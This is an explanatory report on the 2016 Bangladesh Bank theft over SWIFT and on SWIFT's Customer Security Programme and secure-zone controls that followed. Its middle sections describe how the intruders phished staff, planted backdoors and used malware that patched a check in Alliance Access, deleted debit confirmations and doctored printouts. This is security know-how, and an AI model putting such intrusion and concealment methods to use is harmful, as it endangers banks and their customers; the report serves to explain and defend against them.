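# SWIFT's Customer Security Programme and its secure zone after the Bangladesh Bank theft

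## How the Bangladesh Bank theft was carried out

SWIFT is a member-owned cooperative that carries payment messages between financial institutions. In February 2016, thieves who had broken into the computers of Bangladesh Bank, the central bank of Bangladesh, used its SWIFT terminals to order transfers of almost $1 billion from its account in New York, and $81 million disappeared. SWIFT responded with the Customer Security Programme, a set of security controls for the institutions on its network. The programme centres on the secure zone, a separate part of an institution's network that holds its SWIFT systems, where logging in should not depend on the accounts staff use for email and office work. Developers of AI models have a similar need to protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, from an intruder who already has free access to the office network.

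Whether a secure zone would have stopped the Bangladesh Bank theft depends on how the thieves got into the bank's network and what they did there. Much of this is now public, but one important step has not been disclosed.

### Paying by message

Central banks keep much of their foreign money in accounts abroad. Bangladesh Bank held dollars at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed), the part of the US central bank that serves foreign central banks. To make a payment from that account, Bangladesh Bank sent the New York Fed a SWIFT message stating the sum, the receiving account and the bank that held it. SWIFT carried the message but did not move the money. The New York Fed debited the account and sent the funds on, sometimes through a correspondent bank, an intermediary that holds accounts for other banks. It then sent Bangladesh Bank a confirmation of the debit and statements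 of the balance, also through SWIFT. Bangladesh Bank relied on these messages to see what had left its account, which is why the thieves later tried to hide them.

An institution connected to SWIFT, which SWIFT calls a "user", creates, approves and sends its messages with software called a messaging interface. Bangladesh Bank used SWIFT's own product, Alliance Access, which had more than 2,000 installations worldwide, according to SecurityWeek. Operators enter or approve payments, and administrators maintain the servers and database that the software uses. At Bangladesh Bank, the software kept a copy of each message in that database and sent copies to a printer.

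The New York Fed pays on such a message because authentication proves that it came from Bangladesh Bank's own SWIFT connection and that nobody altered it on the way. Authentication does not prove who entered the message. A thief who controls the bank's messaging interface therefore does not need to forge the authentication, since the interface authenticates the thief's orders exactly as it does the bank's.

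### Directories and the people who run them

Most large organisations manage user accounts through a directory service, a central system that stores the accounts and checks who may log in to what, instead of keeping a separate list of users on each computer. Microsoft's Active Directory is a common example. With single sign-on, a person who has logged in once can open other systems without typing a password again, because those systems rely on the first check. A second login factor is proof required in addition to the password, such as a code from a phone or a small device, so that a stolen password is not enough to log in.

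In Active Directory, a "domain" is the set of accounts and computers managed through one directory. A domain administrator controls the whole directory and can reset anybody's password, create new accounts and install software on any computer in the domain. A thief who takes over the administrator's account can do the same.

If the SWIFT servers belong to the same domain as the office computers, a thief who breaks in through one clerk's email and gains domain administrator rights can also log in to the SWIFT servers. If the servers have separate accounts, the thief needs something more, such as an operator's password for those servers, a flaw in their software or help from an employee.

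### From a job application to the SWIFT servers

The fullest public account of the intrusion is *Criminal Complaint* (2018), a sworn affidavit by FBI agent Nathan Shields supporting US charges against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer. Shields writes that the hackers were looking up banks in Bangladesh online as early as 7 October 2014, sixteen months before the theft.

On 29 January 2015, the thieves used one of their email accounts to send ten spear-phishing messages (deceptive emails aimed at chosen people) to sixteen addresses at Bangladesh Bank. The writer posed as a keen job applicant and linked to a résumé in a compressed file. Two more messages went to ten recipients on 23 February. Investigators later found that at least three of the bank's computers had tried to download the file between 29 January and 24 February. Shields concludes that the emails got staff to download what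 the thieves had sent, but says only that the links may have hosted the malware that first gave the thieves access to the network.

By March 2015 the intruders had moved within the network and saved a backdoor, a program that let them return at will. The backdoor could transfer files, pack them into archives and run programs. Its traffic imitated TLS, the encryption that protects ordinary web browsing. Many intrusion detection systems ignore such traffic because it is assumed to be normal and impossible for them to decrypt.

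The affidavit has little about events inside the bank over the next ten months and more about preparations elsewhere. In May 2015 somebody opened bank accounts in the Philippines in fictitious names. By 24 June one of the group's email accounts had 37 Bangladesh Bank staff addresses in its contacts. In August the same job application went out to other banks in Bangladesh.

The intruders became more active in January 2016. On the 20th they scheduled the installation of a second backdoor, which investigators call NESTEGG. It ran in a computer's memory and left almost nothing on the disk. About thirty seconds after the installation, a firewall setting changed to allow incoming traffic on one port, and malware began to receive commands through it. Bangladeshi police later said that the bank had no firewall. Both statements could be true if the setting belonged to a single computer's built-in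 firewall, but Shields does not specify. On the 27th a program crashed, probably while an intruder was removing traces. The crash left a copy of the computer's memory, in which the FBI found two internet domains that the group controlled.

On 29 January the intruders moved from machine to machine and reached the system that the bank called SWIFTLIVE, which ran Alliance Access. They tried to log in at least four times, then deleted some of the evidence of these attempts but missed the rest. One of the remaining records showed a login attempt using the name of a currency exchange business in South America. Bangladesh Bank confirmed that it had no account of that name. The same group was also attacking the currency exchange, and Shields believes the intruders entered its name by mistake while running several break-ins at once.

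### Thirty-five orders

The thieves sent thirty-five payment orders, totalling about $951 million, to the New York Fed on Thursday 4 February, New York time, as the Bangladeshi weekend of Friday and Saturday was beginning. The orders used the invented names and real account numbers from the Philippines.

The New York Fed first refused all the transfer orders. An official at the New York Fed and another at Bangladesh Bank told Reuters that the orders lacked information needed for the transfers (Das and Spicer, 2016, *NY Fed first rejected cyber-heist transfers, then moved $81 million*). The thieves corrected and resubmitted the orders, and the New York Fed paid five of them. Within a few minutes, it cleared payments of $6 million, $30 million, $20 million and $25 million to four accounts at Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC) in Manila, according to *How millions from the Bangladesh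 Bank heist disappeared*, a Reuters report in The Daily Star. The fifth payment, $20 million, went to an account in Sri Lanka in the name of a foundation.

### The malware that hid the debits

Once the New York Fed had paid, confirmations of the debits would return to Dhaka, enter the Alliance Access database and be printed, and staff would see them. The thieves built a tool to prevent this, and someone in Bangladesh later uploaded samples of it to an online malware collection. *Two bytes to $951m*, published in April 2016 by the British defence and security company BAE Systems, analyses the tool and takes its name from the tool's first step.

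Alliance Access contained a check that ended in a conditional jump, a two-byte instruction that sent the program to a failure routine if the check failed. The malware searched the running programs for one that had loaded the SWIFT component that started and backed up the database, then overwrote the jump in memory with two instructions that do nothing. The check still ran, but the program continued as though it had passed, whatever the result. BAE Systems did not establish exactly what the check was for, but concluded that the change let the malware carry out transactions in the bank's own message database.

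The tool then read the SWIFT messages on the server and searched them for strings listed in its configuration file. The researchers expected these strings to be the identifiers of the thieves' transfers. When the tool found a matching debit confirmation, it extracted the transfer's reference, looked up the message's internal number and deleted the records. It also changed the amounts in messages that reported balances, because the account statement would otherwise have shown that $101 million was missing, even with the confirmations deleted.

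The malware also tampered with the bank's printed records. *Bangladesh Bank exposed to hackers by cheap switches, no firewall*, a Reuters report in The Daily Star, describes a locked SWIFT room with four servers, four monitors and a printer that automatically produced a list of the previous day's transactions. The malware intercepted confirmations on their way to the printer and made doctored copies. It wrote the copies in the command language of a specific model, the HP LaserJet 400 M401, and submitted them for printing with a legitimate tool from SWIFT's software. It then overwrote the temporary files with zeros.

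The malware also reported every hour to a server abroad whether anyone had logged in to or out of the bank's SWIFT terminal. Nextgov's *Bangladesh Bank Robbers Compromised Global Financial System to Hide Their Tracks* (2016) places the server in Egypt and mentions the update that SWIFT issued on 25 April to block the malware.

The files' timestamps suggest that the thieves worked in a hurry. They compiled one component on 4 February and two more on 5 February, including the one that altered the check, which is stamped 11:46. If that timestamp is genuine, the tool did not exist when the orders went to New York. The thieves used it to hide the orders, and BAE Systems could not explain how they sent them.

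The tool was set to run until 6 a.m. on 6 February and then have a companion program erase it. Bank staff shut the server down on 5 February. According to Shields, the delete instruction failed when they restarted the server the next day, so the evidence survived.

### Which alarm stopped which payment

BAE Systems puts the attempted theft at $951 million, of which $101 million left the account in New York. An accident kept the other $850 million there, and a different accident brought back $20 million of the $101 million.

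| Orders | Sum | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $81 million | The New York Fed paid them to accounts at RCBC in Manila |
| 1 | $20 million | The New York Fed paid it; banks further along queried a misspelt name and the money came back |
| 30 | about $850 million | The New York Fed held them for a sanctions review and never paid |

The Sri Lankan order misspelled "foundation" as "fundation". The Daily Star reported that the error led Deutsche Bank, an intermediary in the transfer, and a bank in Sri Lanka to ask Bangladesh Bank about the payment. Bangladesh Bank got the money back. Shields gives credit only to the receiving bank. In both accounts, the New York Fed had already released the payment.

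The thirty large orders stopped for another reason. In July 2016, in BusinessLIVE's *How New York Fed fumbled over the Bangladesh Bank cyber heist* (2016), Das and Spicer traced it to the name Jupiter in the address of the Philippine bank that was to receive the money. An oil tanker and a shipping company called Jupiter were under US sanctions against Iran. The coincidence raised concern at the New York Fed and led its staff to look harder at the orders. It did not stop the four orders that the New York Fed paid, although these were also for accounts at RCBC's branch in Jupiter Street.

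Earlier reports gave different explanations. In Lincoln Daily News' *Before massive Bangladesh heist, New York Fed feared such cyber attacks*, Reuters' banking sources said that a thief's typing error and an unusual number of payments to private entities had alerted the New York Fed. Dark Reading's *Bangladesh Bank Heist* (2016) reports that one order was stopped over spelling and thirty were held for sanctions review. This division fits the sums best. Staff may well have noticed the unusual payees too, once the sanctions match had made them look. Still, the Jupiter explanation rests on unnamed sources.

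Neither alarm tested for fraud by someone who controlled the sender's system. In June, Reuters reported in a story carried by Fortune (2016) that, according to New York Fed officials, their reviews of SWIFT requests looked mainly for money laundering and for payments to sanctioned people and entities. In the story that Lincoln Daily News ran, one official had conceded that the automated scanners would not protect the bank against fraudulent transfers.

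### Where the money went

Dhaka asked for the payments to be stopped, but Monday 8 February was a public holiday in the Philippines. On the 9th, RCBC carried out the transfers even though it had received the requests, according to the Bangladeshi government's inquiry as reported by The Daily Star. The governor of Bangladesh Bank, Atiur Rahman, told the inquiry that his Philippine counterpart had advised him to keep the theft strictly secret in order to get the money back. Rahman did not report the theft to any intelligence agency until 1 March, the day after a Manila newspaper broke the story.

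The $81 million was converted into Philippine pesos and went to three casinos. The news outlet bdnews24.com reported in Bangla on 25 November 2026 that Bangladesh had recovered $15 million from the Philippines, where the authorities got it from the owner of one casino, and that $66.4 million was still missing. Including the $20 million from Sri Lanka, Bangladesh has recovered about a third of the money that left its account.

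In September 2025 a court in Dhaka ordered the confiscation of $81 million from RCBC (BSS, *Dhaka Court orders confiscation of $81m from RCBC in BB reserve heist*, 2025). The order does not by itself transfer money held in Manila. According to the news agency UNB, the head of the police's Criminal Investigation Department said the government would now pursue the sum through Philippine law and international conventions. He also said the Philippines had so far returned $68,000, which is hard to reconcile with the $15 million unless he was leaving out the casino money.

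### Who did it

US prosecutors filed a complaint on 8 June 2018 charging Park with one count each of conspiracy to commit computer fraud and conspiracy to commit wire fraud, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*. They say Park worked for Chosun Expo, a front company for the North Korean government, and belonged to a team that security researchers call the Lazarus Group. They allege that this team also attacked Sony Pictures in 2014 and other banks before and after the Bangladesh Bank theft.

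Some of the links that Shields draws are hard to explain by chance. One of the email accounts used to contact Bangladesh Bank staff had also been registered with a file-sharing service that Sony used. Malware from Bangladesh Bank and from a bank in Vietnam contained the same routine, which overwrites a file with random data, renames it and then deletes it. The password used to install NESTEGG in Dhaka had 24 apparently random characters, and all but the opening ones matched a password that a foreign agency had recovered from a separate North Korean break-in. Shields concedes that any single trait in the malware might mean only that somebody had shared or sold the code, and bases the case on the number of traits. An affidavit of this kind has to show only probable cause, a much lower standard than is required at trial.

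### The quarrel over blame

In April 2016, Mohammad Shah Alam, who led the forensic institute of Bangladesh's criminal police, said the bank had no firewall and had connected the computers on its SWIFT network with second-hand switches that cost $10, according to a Reuters report in Fortune, *How Hackers May Have Pulled Off the $81 Million Bangladesh Central Bank Heist* (2016). A switch connects computers in a local network. More expensive "managed" switches let engineers divide that network into separate ones, and Alam said in The Daily Star that the bank could have used them to isolate its SWIFT room. He thought the bank should also have staffed the room at all hours, including weekends.

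Alam blamed SWIFT as well. He told Reuters that SWIFT was responsible for pointing out such weaknesses, and that the police had found no evidence that it did so before the theft. Fortune (2016) also reported the charge. A Bangladesh Bank spokesman made a similar complaint in Finextra's *No firewall and $10 routers blamed in Bangladesh Bank heist*, saying that SWIFT's engineers told the bank to upgrade the switches only when they visited after the theft.

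In May the police went further. According to a Reuters story of 9 May in Fortune (2016), they said that SWIFT's own technicians had made the bank vulnerable in late 2015, when they connected the SWIFT system to a new domestic settlement system and left it, without a firewall, on a network shared with about 5,000 other computers. SWIFT publicly rejected the allegation and said that each user is responsible for the security of its own systems. In SWIFT's favour, the same Reuters story, in another edition of Fortune (2016), reports that scores of banks had connected settlement systems to SWIFT in this way and none had reported trouble with the connection. The intruders also had a backdoor in the bank's network by March 2015, months before the technicians came, so the technicians' work cannot account for the break-in, though it could account for how easily the intruders later reached the SWIFT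 servers.

Two Bangladesh Bank officials said the bank held both the New York Fed and SWIFT partly responsible, Reuters reported in Fortune's *Bangladesh Says NY Fed Responsible for Country's Missing $81 Million* (2016). The New York Fed answered that the orders were "fully authenticated" and carried the correct codes, as quoted in ABA Journal's *Apparent cyberthieves used Bangladesh bank codes to get $100M*. This is correct as an account of how SWIFT payments work, but Das and Spicer found that the New York Fed had turned down the same orders hours earlier. Shehriyar Antia, a former New York Fed adviser, said in Lincoln Daily News that a bank must balance letting its customers make new payments promptly against catching obvious frauds. The thirty-five orders look like fair candidates for obvious fraud, because many of them would have sent a central bank's money to private payees, and all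 of them were defective the first time and then sent again.

The Bangladeshi inquiry, led by the former central bank governor Mohammed Farashuddin, divided responsibility among Bangladesh Bank, SWIFT and the New York Fed, and also faulted RCBC.

The suspicion that the bank's own staff were involved remains unresolved. According to bdnews24.com, officials close to the matter thought in 2016 that a ring inside the country had helped. The bank's complaint to the police that March named no suspects. Ten years later, the police have still not produced their investigation report. On 25 November 2026 they missed the deadline for the hundredth time, and the court gave them until 30 December. Shields's affidavit mentions no insider in its account of the forensic findings, but this does not clear the staff, since its purpose was to tie Park to the attack.

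### How the thieves got their credentials

Richard Dzina, a New York Fed executive, said in May 2016 that the hackers had got through because they had acquired valid credentials to order the transfers, Fortune reported. Shields writes that, in the group's bank thefts generally, access to a bank's SWIFT computer allowed the group to impersonate employees authorised to create and send messages. Neither account explains how, in the six days between the failed attempt to log in to SWIFTLIVE on 29 January and the orders of 4 February, the thieves got the software to accept them as authorised operators.

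By 5 February, the thieves very probably had administrator's rights on the SWIFT server itself and no longer needed any password that protected its message database. According to BAE Systems, the malware kept its files in the personal folder of an account called Administrator and opened the database with the highest level of privilege. The command it used for this contains no password. In Oracle's database software, that form of the command relies on the operating system's login, so anyone with sufficient rights on the server gets in. The folder does not show whether the thieves had the chief account of a single Windows computer or that of a whole domain, because both are called "Administrator" by default. The log-in attempts do not show this either, because Shields does not specify whether SWIFTLIVE checked names against its own list or against the bank's directory.

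Rights over the server are also separate from an operator's login to Alliance Access. The thieves might have recorded passwords as operators typed them, guessed a weak password, used a session left open or had help from a member of staff. The public evidence is compatible with all of these possibilities but doesn't confirm any of them.

A separate directory might not have stopped the theft. If the SWIFT servers took their accounts from the office directory, separation would have blocked one route, but the thieves had already spent a year in the network and might have found another. If the servers already kept their own accounts, that separation did not stop the thieves. A recorded password works in either arrangement. A second login factor would have been a better defence against recorded passwords, at least until the thieves controlled the server that checked it. The missing barrier in the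 network is much better documented. Whatever passwords they had, the intruders could reach SWIFTLIVE from elsewhere in the bank's network, and they tried to log in to it at least four times.

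## The programme SWIFT created and whom it binds

In 2016 SWIFT had no authority over how Bangladesh Bank laid out its network. The bank owned the servers, bought the switches and issued the passwords. In a conference speech on 24 May 2016, SWIFT's chief executive, Gottfried Leibbrandt, said that thieves had used the method from the Bangladesh Bank theft on at least two other banks (SWIFT, 2016). He also said that SWIFT could not secure its customers' environments or assume responsibility for them, and that it was "not a regulator". He then announced the Customer Security Programme (CSP), which SWIFT soon used to set security requirements for its customers.

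### Rules by contract

The banks that use SWIFT own it, and in 2016 its directors came from those banks. When the board unanimously approved the new controls that September, the industry was in effect setting a rule for itself. The rule binds users through the terms they accept in order to use the network, not through a statute. Those terms now require a yearly attestation, in which each user declares how far it complies. Failing to file one is a breach of contract, according to *Swift Customer Security Programme v2026*, a guide from BDO, an accounting firm that assesses SWIFT users. A user that reports shortcomings in its attestation stays connected, though its supervisor and the banks it deals with can learn of them.

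A contract also reaches further than any national regulator. SWIFT connected more than 11,000 institutions in over 200 countries and territories, and its September announcement applied the standards to all of them. That included institutions that connect through a service bureau, a company that runs the SWIFT link for others. A bank that disliked the new terms could hardly leave, because the banks it pays are on the same network.

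Leibbrandt gave the owners two reasons to accept the burden. He said a bank that loses control of its payment channels can go out of business, whereas a retailer that loses card details suffers embarrassment and some liability. The second reason was that banks act on each other's messages, so one bank's weak security endangers the rest. The New York Fed, for example, had just paid five fraudulent orders that carried valid authentication.

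### From the speech to the final text

The programme Leibbrandt described in May had five parts: sharing information about attacks, hardening the software that customers run, better guidelines with a framework for auditing them, help spotting unusual payments, and certification of outside providers. SWIFT says it launched the programme in June.

By 27 September the guidelines had become obligations. SWIFT (2016) announced 16 mandatory controls, which every user would have to attest to each year, and 11 advisory controls. The plan for outside providers had softened, at least in wording. In May SWIFT intended to "introduce certification requirements" for them, and in September it spoke of enhancing their support.

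SWIFT planned to send users the detailed controls at the end of October, take comments through their national member groups for two months, and publish the final text at the end of March 2017. The text came out in April, according to the law firm HSF Kramer, and users had from July until the end of the year to file their first attestations. SWIFT now issues a new version of the document, called the Customer Security Controls Framework (CSCF), every year.

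Eleven months is quick for a rulebook covering so many institutions. It probably helped that security engineers already knew most of what was in it, although the requirement that every user meet the same minimum was new. SWIFT's *Understand Controls* explains that each control is aligned with established standards, including ISO 27002 and the payment card industry's PCI DSS.

### What the controls cover

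The framework has three objectives, divided into seven families of controls. The first digit of a control's number gives its family, so control 2.4 belongs to the second family.

| Objective | Family | Typical controls |
|---|---|---|
| Secure your environment | 1. Restrict internet access and separate critical systems from general IT | Protecting the local SWIFT systems; limiting administrator accounts |
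| | 2. Reduce attack surface and vulnerabilities | Software updates; hardening of systems |
| | 3. Physically secure the environment | Keeping unauthorised people away from equipment |
| Know and limit access | 4. Prevent compromise of credentials | Password rules; a second login factor |
| | 5. Manage identities and segregate privileges | Giving each person only the access the job needs |
| Detect and respond | 6. Detect anomalous activity | Protection against malware; logging |
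| | 7. Plan for incident response and information sharing | Incident plans; staff training |

Most of the control families correspond to something that went wrong in Dhaka. Physical security is the exception, because the SWIFT room was locked and the thieves came in through the network.

### From 16 mandatory controls to 26

The number of mandatory controls has risen by ten since 2017, while the framework as a whole has grown by only five.

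| Version | Mandatory | Advisory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version (April 2017) | 16 | 11 | 27 |
| v2021 | 22 | 9 | 31 |
| v2024 | 25 | 7 | 32 |
| v2025 | 25 | 7 | 32 |
| v2026 | 26 | 6 | 32 |

SWIFT's *Keep your cyber defences strong* (2021) gives the figures for v2021 and lists the controls that had recently become mandatory, two in v2020 and one in v2021, so there were 21 mandatory controls in v2020 and 19 in v2019. The three additions covered virtualisation platforms, critical interface components and internet access. Users were still attesting against v2019 at the end of 2020, so they had to adopt all three together in 2021.

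Three more controls became mandatory between v2021 and v2024. Open Security Architecture's *SWIFT Customer Security Controls Framework v2024* gives the totals for v2024, and the consultancy Elevate Consult lists the same totals for v2025. SWIFT published v2026 on 1 July 2025, with 26 mandatory and 6 advisory controls. Deloitte's *80% of major financial institutions failed their initial 2025 Swift CSP assessment* gives the same figures.

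SWIFT normally introduces a control as advisory before making it mandatory, which gives users at least two yearly cycles to plan and budget, according to SWIFT's *Reinforcing the security of the global banking system*. SWIFT publishes each version of the controls in July, a year before it takes effect, and users attest to it between July and December of the following year. A control that first appeared as advisory in July 2026 could therefore become mandatory in the July 2027 version at the earliest, and users would have until December 2028 to attest to it. SWIFT can issue an emergency release but rarely does.

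Control 2.4, which v2026 made mandatory, is being phased in even more gradually. It protects data travelling between a user's SWIFT systems and the first back-office systems they exchange data with, such as a bank's payment software. Under v2026 only new connections must comply, but BDO expects the requirement to extend to older ones in v2028.

The slow timetable suits banks, which have to budget for the work and test it, but it is less suited to defending against fast-changing attacks. BDO reports that SWIFT has added no AI-specific controls in response to the threat from advanced AI systems, and that it expects users to apply the existing controls with more urgency.

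By the same calendar, CSCF v2027 was due in July 2026. A SWIFT webinar for users preparing their 2026 attestations lists "CSCF v2027 readiness" among its topics, which suggests that the new version came out on schedule. SWIFT's public guides to the controls do not describe any changes in v2027. Users must attest to v2026 by 31 December 2026.

### Five architecture types

How much of the framework applies to a user depends on its architecture type, SWIFT's classification of how much of the connection the user runs itself. A user with a full installation runs a messaging interface and a communication interface, which links it to SWIFT's network. Users with lighter set-ups leave one or both interfaces to a provider.

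| Type | What the user runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | The communication interface, usually with the messaging interface | A central bank with a complete SWIFT installation in its own data centre |
| A2 | The messaging interface only | A bank that creates messages on its own servers and sends them through a service bureau |
| A3 | A SWIFT connector, a lighter piece of SWIFT software | A bank whose payment system feeds an interface that SWIFT hosts |
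| A4 | A customer connector, which is not SWIFT software | A company whose treasury system sends payment files to a service bureau |
| B | None of these | A small fund manager whose staff type each payment into a provider's web page |

Bangladesh Bank ran Alliance Access on its own servers, so it would probably be classed as architecture type A1 today, or A2 if someone else ran its communication interface.

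The type matters because each control lists the components it covers, and a user can only protect components it has. A fund manager that works through a provider's web page has no message database for malware to alter, but the provider does. Outsourcing does not end the user's responsibility, and BDO notes that the user must still obtain assurance that its provider complies.

The boundary between types A4 and B moved in v2026. SWIFT previously only recommended protecting customer client connectors, small programs that automatically pass payment data to a provider's server. It now requires this protection, and only users whose staff enter every payment by hand can still attest as type B. Ordinary file-transfer programs can count as connectors. According to the security firm usd, the mandatory controls for connectors now include those on administrator accounts, internet access, security updates,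 passwords and multi-factor authentication.

Elevate Consult describes the typical case as an institution that attested as type B because its SWIFT set-up looked isolated, although scheduled transfers or scripts were moving payment messages into other systems. The institution becomes type A4 without changing its technology. The total number of mandatory controls went up by one in v2026, but the number that applies to such an institution rises by far more.

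### The objective binds, the guideline suggests

Each control in the framework has an objective, a list of the components in scope and a description of the risks it is meant to reduce. It also has implementation guidelines, which give SWIFT's suggested way of meeting the objective. To comply, a user has to meet the objective, address the risks and cover the components that apply to its architecture type. It may follow the guidelines or use another method that meets the same requirements.

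Control 2.4, for example, requires banks to keep data confidential, unaltered and authentic as it moves between the SWIFT systems and the back office. BDO describes two ways to do this. A bank can encrypt the data from end to end, so that the machines in between cannot read it, or encrypt each leg separately. The second method leaves the data readable at each intermediate machine, so the bank must protect those machines too. Either method can satisfy the control's objective, even if a guideline describes the other one.

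The same distinction applies to the advice to keep logins for SWIFT systems out of the corporate directory. This advice is a guideline, so SWIFT does not oblige every bank to run a second Active Directory. Some users have no SWIFT servers to put in one, and others may keep local accounts on a handful of machines. But the advice is less optional than an advisory control, because a bank that leaves its SWIFT servers in the corporate directory must still deal with the risk that an intruder who becomes domain administrator can log in to them. If it has no other way to address that risk, it fails a mandatory control.

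A bank can also follow the guideline's wording and miss the objective. If it builds a separate directory for its SWIFT systems but gives administrators the same passwords there as in the office directory, the separation provides very little protection, because an intruder who steals a password in the office can use it in the secure zone.

This flexibility means that somebody must judge whether an unusual arrangement covers the risk. SWIFT gives that task to the independent assessors who have had to support every attestation since v2021, asking them to confirm that a user's controls support compliance with the objectives. Two competent assessors could disagree about the same network, which would be much less likely with a plain checklist. But a checklist detailed enough for a large bank's data centre would make little sense for a fund manager with a web browser. SWIFT does publish more specific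 security guidance separately for its own products, including recommended settings for its messaging interfaces.

### The central banks' part

SWIFT's controls deal with the sending bank's systems. The Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI), a group of central banks that meets at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, took a wider view in its May 2018 strategy, *Reducing the risk of wholesale payments fraud related to endpoint security*. Wholesale payments are the large payments that banks make to each other. An endpoint is a place where an institution connects to a payment or messaging network, such as Bangladesh Bank's SWIFT room.

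ABA Banking Journal's *BIS Outlines Strategy for Improving Risk Management in Wholesale Payments* (2018) reports that the strategy has seven elements, starting with understanding the range of risks and setting security requirements for endpoints. The elements also cover detecting fraud, responding to it and communicating about it. These last three areas were the weak points at the New York Fed and in Manila, where better security in Dhaka would not have helped once the orders had gone out.

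The CPMI had no power to order anyone to carry out its strategy. Its member central banks committed to acting as a "catalyst" in their own jurisdictions and to monitoring progress through 2018 and 2019. In October 2019 the committee followed up with a toolkit, *Reducing the risk of wholesale payments fraud related to endpoint security*. By then central bank governors had also promised to apply the strategy inside their own institutions, which are SWIFT users too.

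Central banks have more direct influence over SWIFT itself. The G10 central banks set up joint oversight in 1997, led by the National Bank of Belgium because SWIFT has its headquarters in that country. According to an article in Financial Forum by the National Bank's head of SWIFT oversight, the overseers relied on memoranda of understanding and five broad expectations, on matters such as information security and communication with users. A wider forum of central banks discussed the CSP. The New York Fed, which had paid the orders the thieves sent over SWIFT, is one of the Federal Reserve's two representatives among the overseers.

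None of this was enforceable in court. The explanatory statement to a bill in the Belgian Chamber of Representatives describes the arrangement as resting mainly on soft law and moral suasion. Parliament passed the bill in 2025. According to Goret, de Guzman and their colleagues at the National Bank of Belgium, the law applies to financial messaging providers whose traffic in a calendar year exceeds a threshold, and it gives the bank stronger powers to demand information and enforce requirements. These requirements include resilience against cyberattacks, a two-tier board and independent directors. The bank expected the law to enter into force in early 2026 and to apply in full once the bank had designated SWIFT a systemic provider, which it planned to do later that year.

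SWIFT's *Supervisory Board Nominations* records that shareholders approved the members of a new supervisory board in June 2026, subject to regulatory approval. In October SWIFT announced the members: a chair, four independent directors and ten directors affiliated with shareholders, according to Asset Servicing Times' *Swift creates new Supervisory Board*.

The Belgian law imposes its duties on SWIFT and does not make the CSCF legally binding on SWIFT's users. A bank in Dhaka or Manila is still bound by its contract with SWIFT and by whatever its own supervisor requires. The National Bank of Belgium can now put legal pressure on SWIFT over SWIFT's security and governance, but it has gained no power to inspect a foreign bank's SWIFT servers.

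## What the secure zone contains and how people and data enter it

Control 1.1 of the framework requires a secure zone, which is meant to stop an intruder elsewhere in the organisation from reaching the SWIFT systems, as the thieves did at Bangladesh Bank. No bank can seal the zone completely, because operators need access and payment orders must arrive from other systems. Control 1.1 and several related controls therefore deal mainly with how people and data enter the zone.

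CSCF v2022, which the compliance site Securitm reproduces, describes the zone in detail, mostly through implementation guidelines. The rules below come from v2022 unless a later version is named. The core of the design has changed little. SWIFT's *Security Conformance Requirements* (2017), written for companies that make messaging interfaces, already had nearly the same list of what belongs in the zone. The v2025 wording of control 1.1, as it appears in the Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping* (2026), still calls for a separated zone that protects SWIFT systems from attacks on the wider enterprise.

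### What belongs inside

| Component | What it does | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Messaging interface | Creates, approves and sends SWIFT messages | Inside |
| Communication interface and SWIFTNet Link | Connect the bank to SWIFT's network | Inside |
| SWIFT connector | Does a similar job in lighter installations | Inside |
| Hardware security module | Holds the secret keys that authenticate messages, in a tamper-resistant device | Inside |
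| Browser-based interface | Supplies the screens that operators open in a web browser | Inside |
| Jump server | Gives people a controlled way to reach the other systems | Inside, or in another zone with similar controls |
| Dedicated operator PC | Serves for SWIFT work and nothing else | Inside |
| General-purpose PC | Serves for office work, email and the web | Outside |
| Back-office systems and middleware | Produce payment orders and pass them on | Either |
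| Test systems | Let staff try out changes | Outside, if fully separate |

The hardware security module stops a thief from copying the keys and sending orders from a computer elsewhere, but not from sending them through the messaging interface itself.

Some SWIFT programs run on the operator's computer instead of in a browser. A bank may install these only on a dedicated PC inside the zone or on the jump server. A test system may stay outside the zone if it has its own hardware security module, has no connection to the live systems and can carry only test traffic. If somebody could switch it to live traffic, the bank must protect it like a live system.

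Every program in the zone needs a reason to be there, and SWIFT gives email as an example of one that may not have one. According to Bottomline's *Swift Customer Security Programme (CSP)*, a guide for its service bureau customers, v2026 adds a requirement that banks restrict two standard Windows tools, PowerShell and WMI. Administrators use them to run commands on other computers, and an intruder with the right account can do the same without bringing in malware.

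Machines inside the zone may communicate freely with each other. SWIFT wants every component to have an equivalent level of protection because the weakest could provide a route to all the rest. The edition of SWIFT's interface requirements that matches CSCF v2024 still requires encryption and mutual authentication between the components, for example between the messaging interface and the communication interface (SWIFT, 2023).

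### Using a zone the bank already has

A bank can put its SWIFT systems in an existing protected area for its production or payment systems instead of building a new zone. SWIFT sets no limit on the size of the area, but everything else in it must then meet the controls that apply to SWIFT components.

That condition makes a large zone expensive. Bangladesh Bank's SWIFT system reportedly shared a network with about 5,000 other computers, and the bank would have had to harden, patch and lock down all of them to turn that network into a secure zone. A small zone is cheaper to protect and has fewer administrators, but more of the bank's payment traffic has to cross its boundary. Including the back office keeps its link to SWIFT inside the zone, but also brings in more machines and people. Neither choice is clearly better for every bank, since a central bank that sends a few large payments a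 day has less to gain from a large zone than a commercial bank whose payment software sends thousands.

### The boundary

Firewalls mark the edge of the zone. SWIFT specifies stateful firewalls at the transport layer, which pass or block traffic based on the addresses and ports at each end. A stateful firewall tracks open connections, so it can let in the reply to a connection that a machine in the zone opened and block the same data if no such connection exists. A bank may add simple access lists on its routers, or application firewalls that inspect the content of the traffic, but SWIFT does not regard these as sufficient alone.

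The zone should have its own firewalls, either physical or virtual. If it shares a firewall with other zones, the bank must make sure that a takeover of the firewall does not expose the SWIFT systems. A bank may use the same switch for the zone and other networks if it divides the switch into virtual networks (VLANs). Better switches at Bangladesh Bank would have met only part of SWIFT's later guideline, because the bank would still have needed a firewall between the VLANs.

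The firewall blocks everything that the bank has not expressly allowed, and SWIFT rules out any "allow any" rule, which would let traffic through whatever its source or destination. The traffic that normally needs permission is short to list:

- messages in both directions between the zone and the back office
- messages in both directions between the zone and SWIFT's own network
- connections from approved office PCs to the jump server
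- logs and backups going out

With a list of approved machines in place, the intruders in Dhaka could not have tried to log in to SWIFTLIVE from just any computer they controlled. They would have had to find an approved PC and get through the jump server, or take over a system whose traffic the firewall let in.

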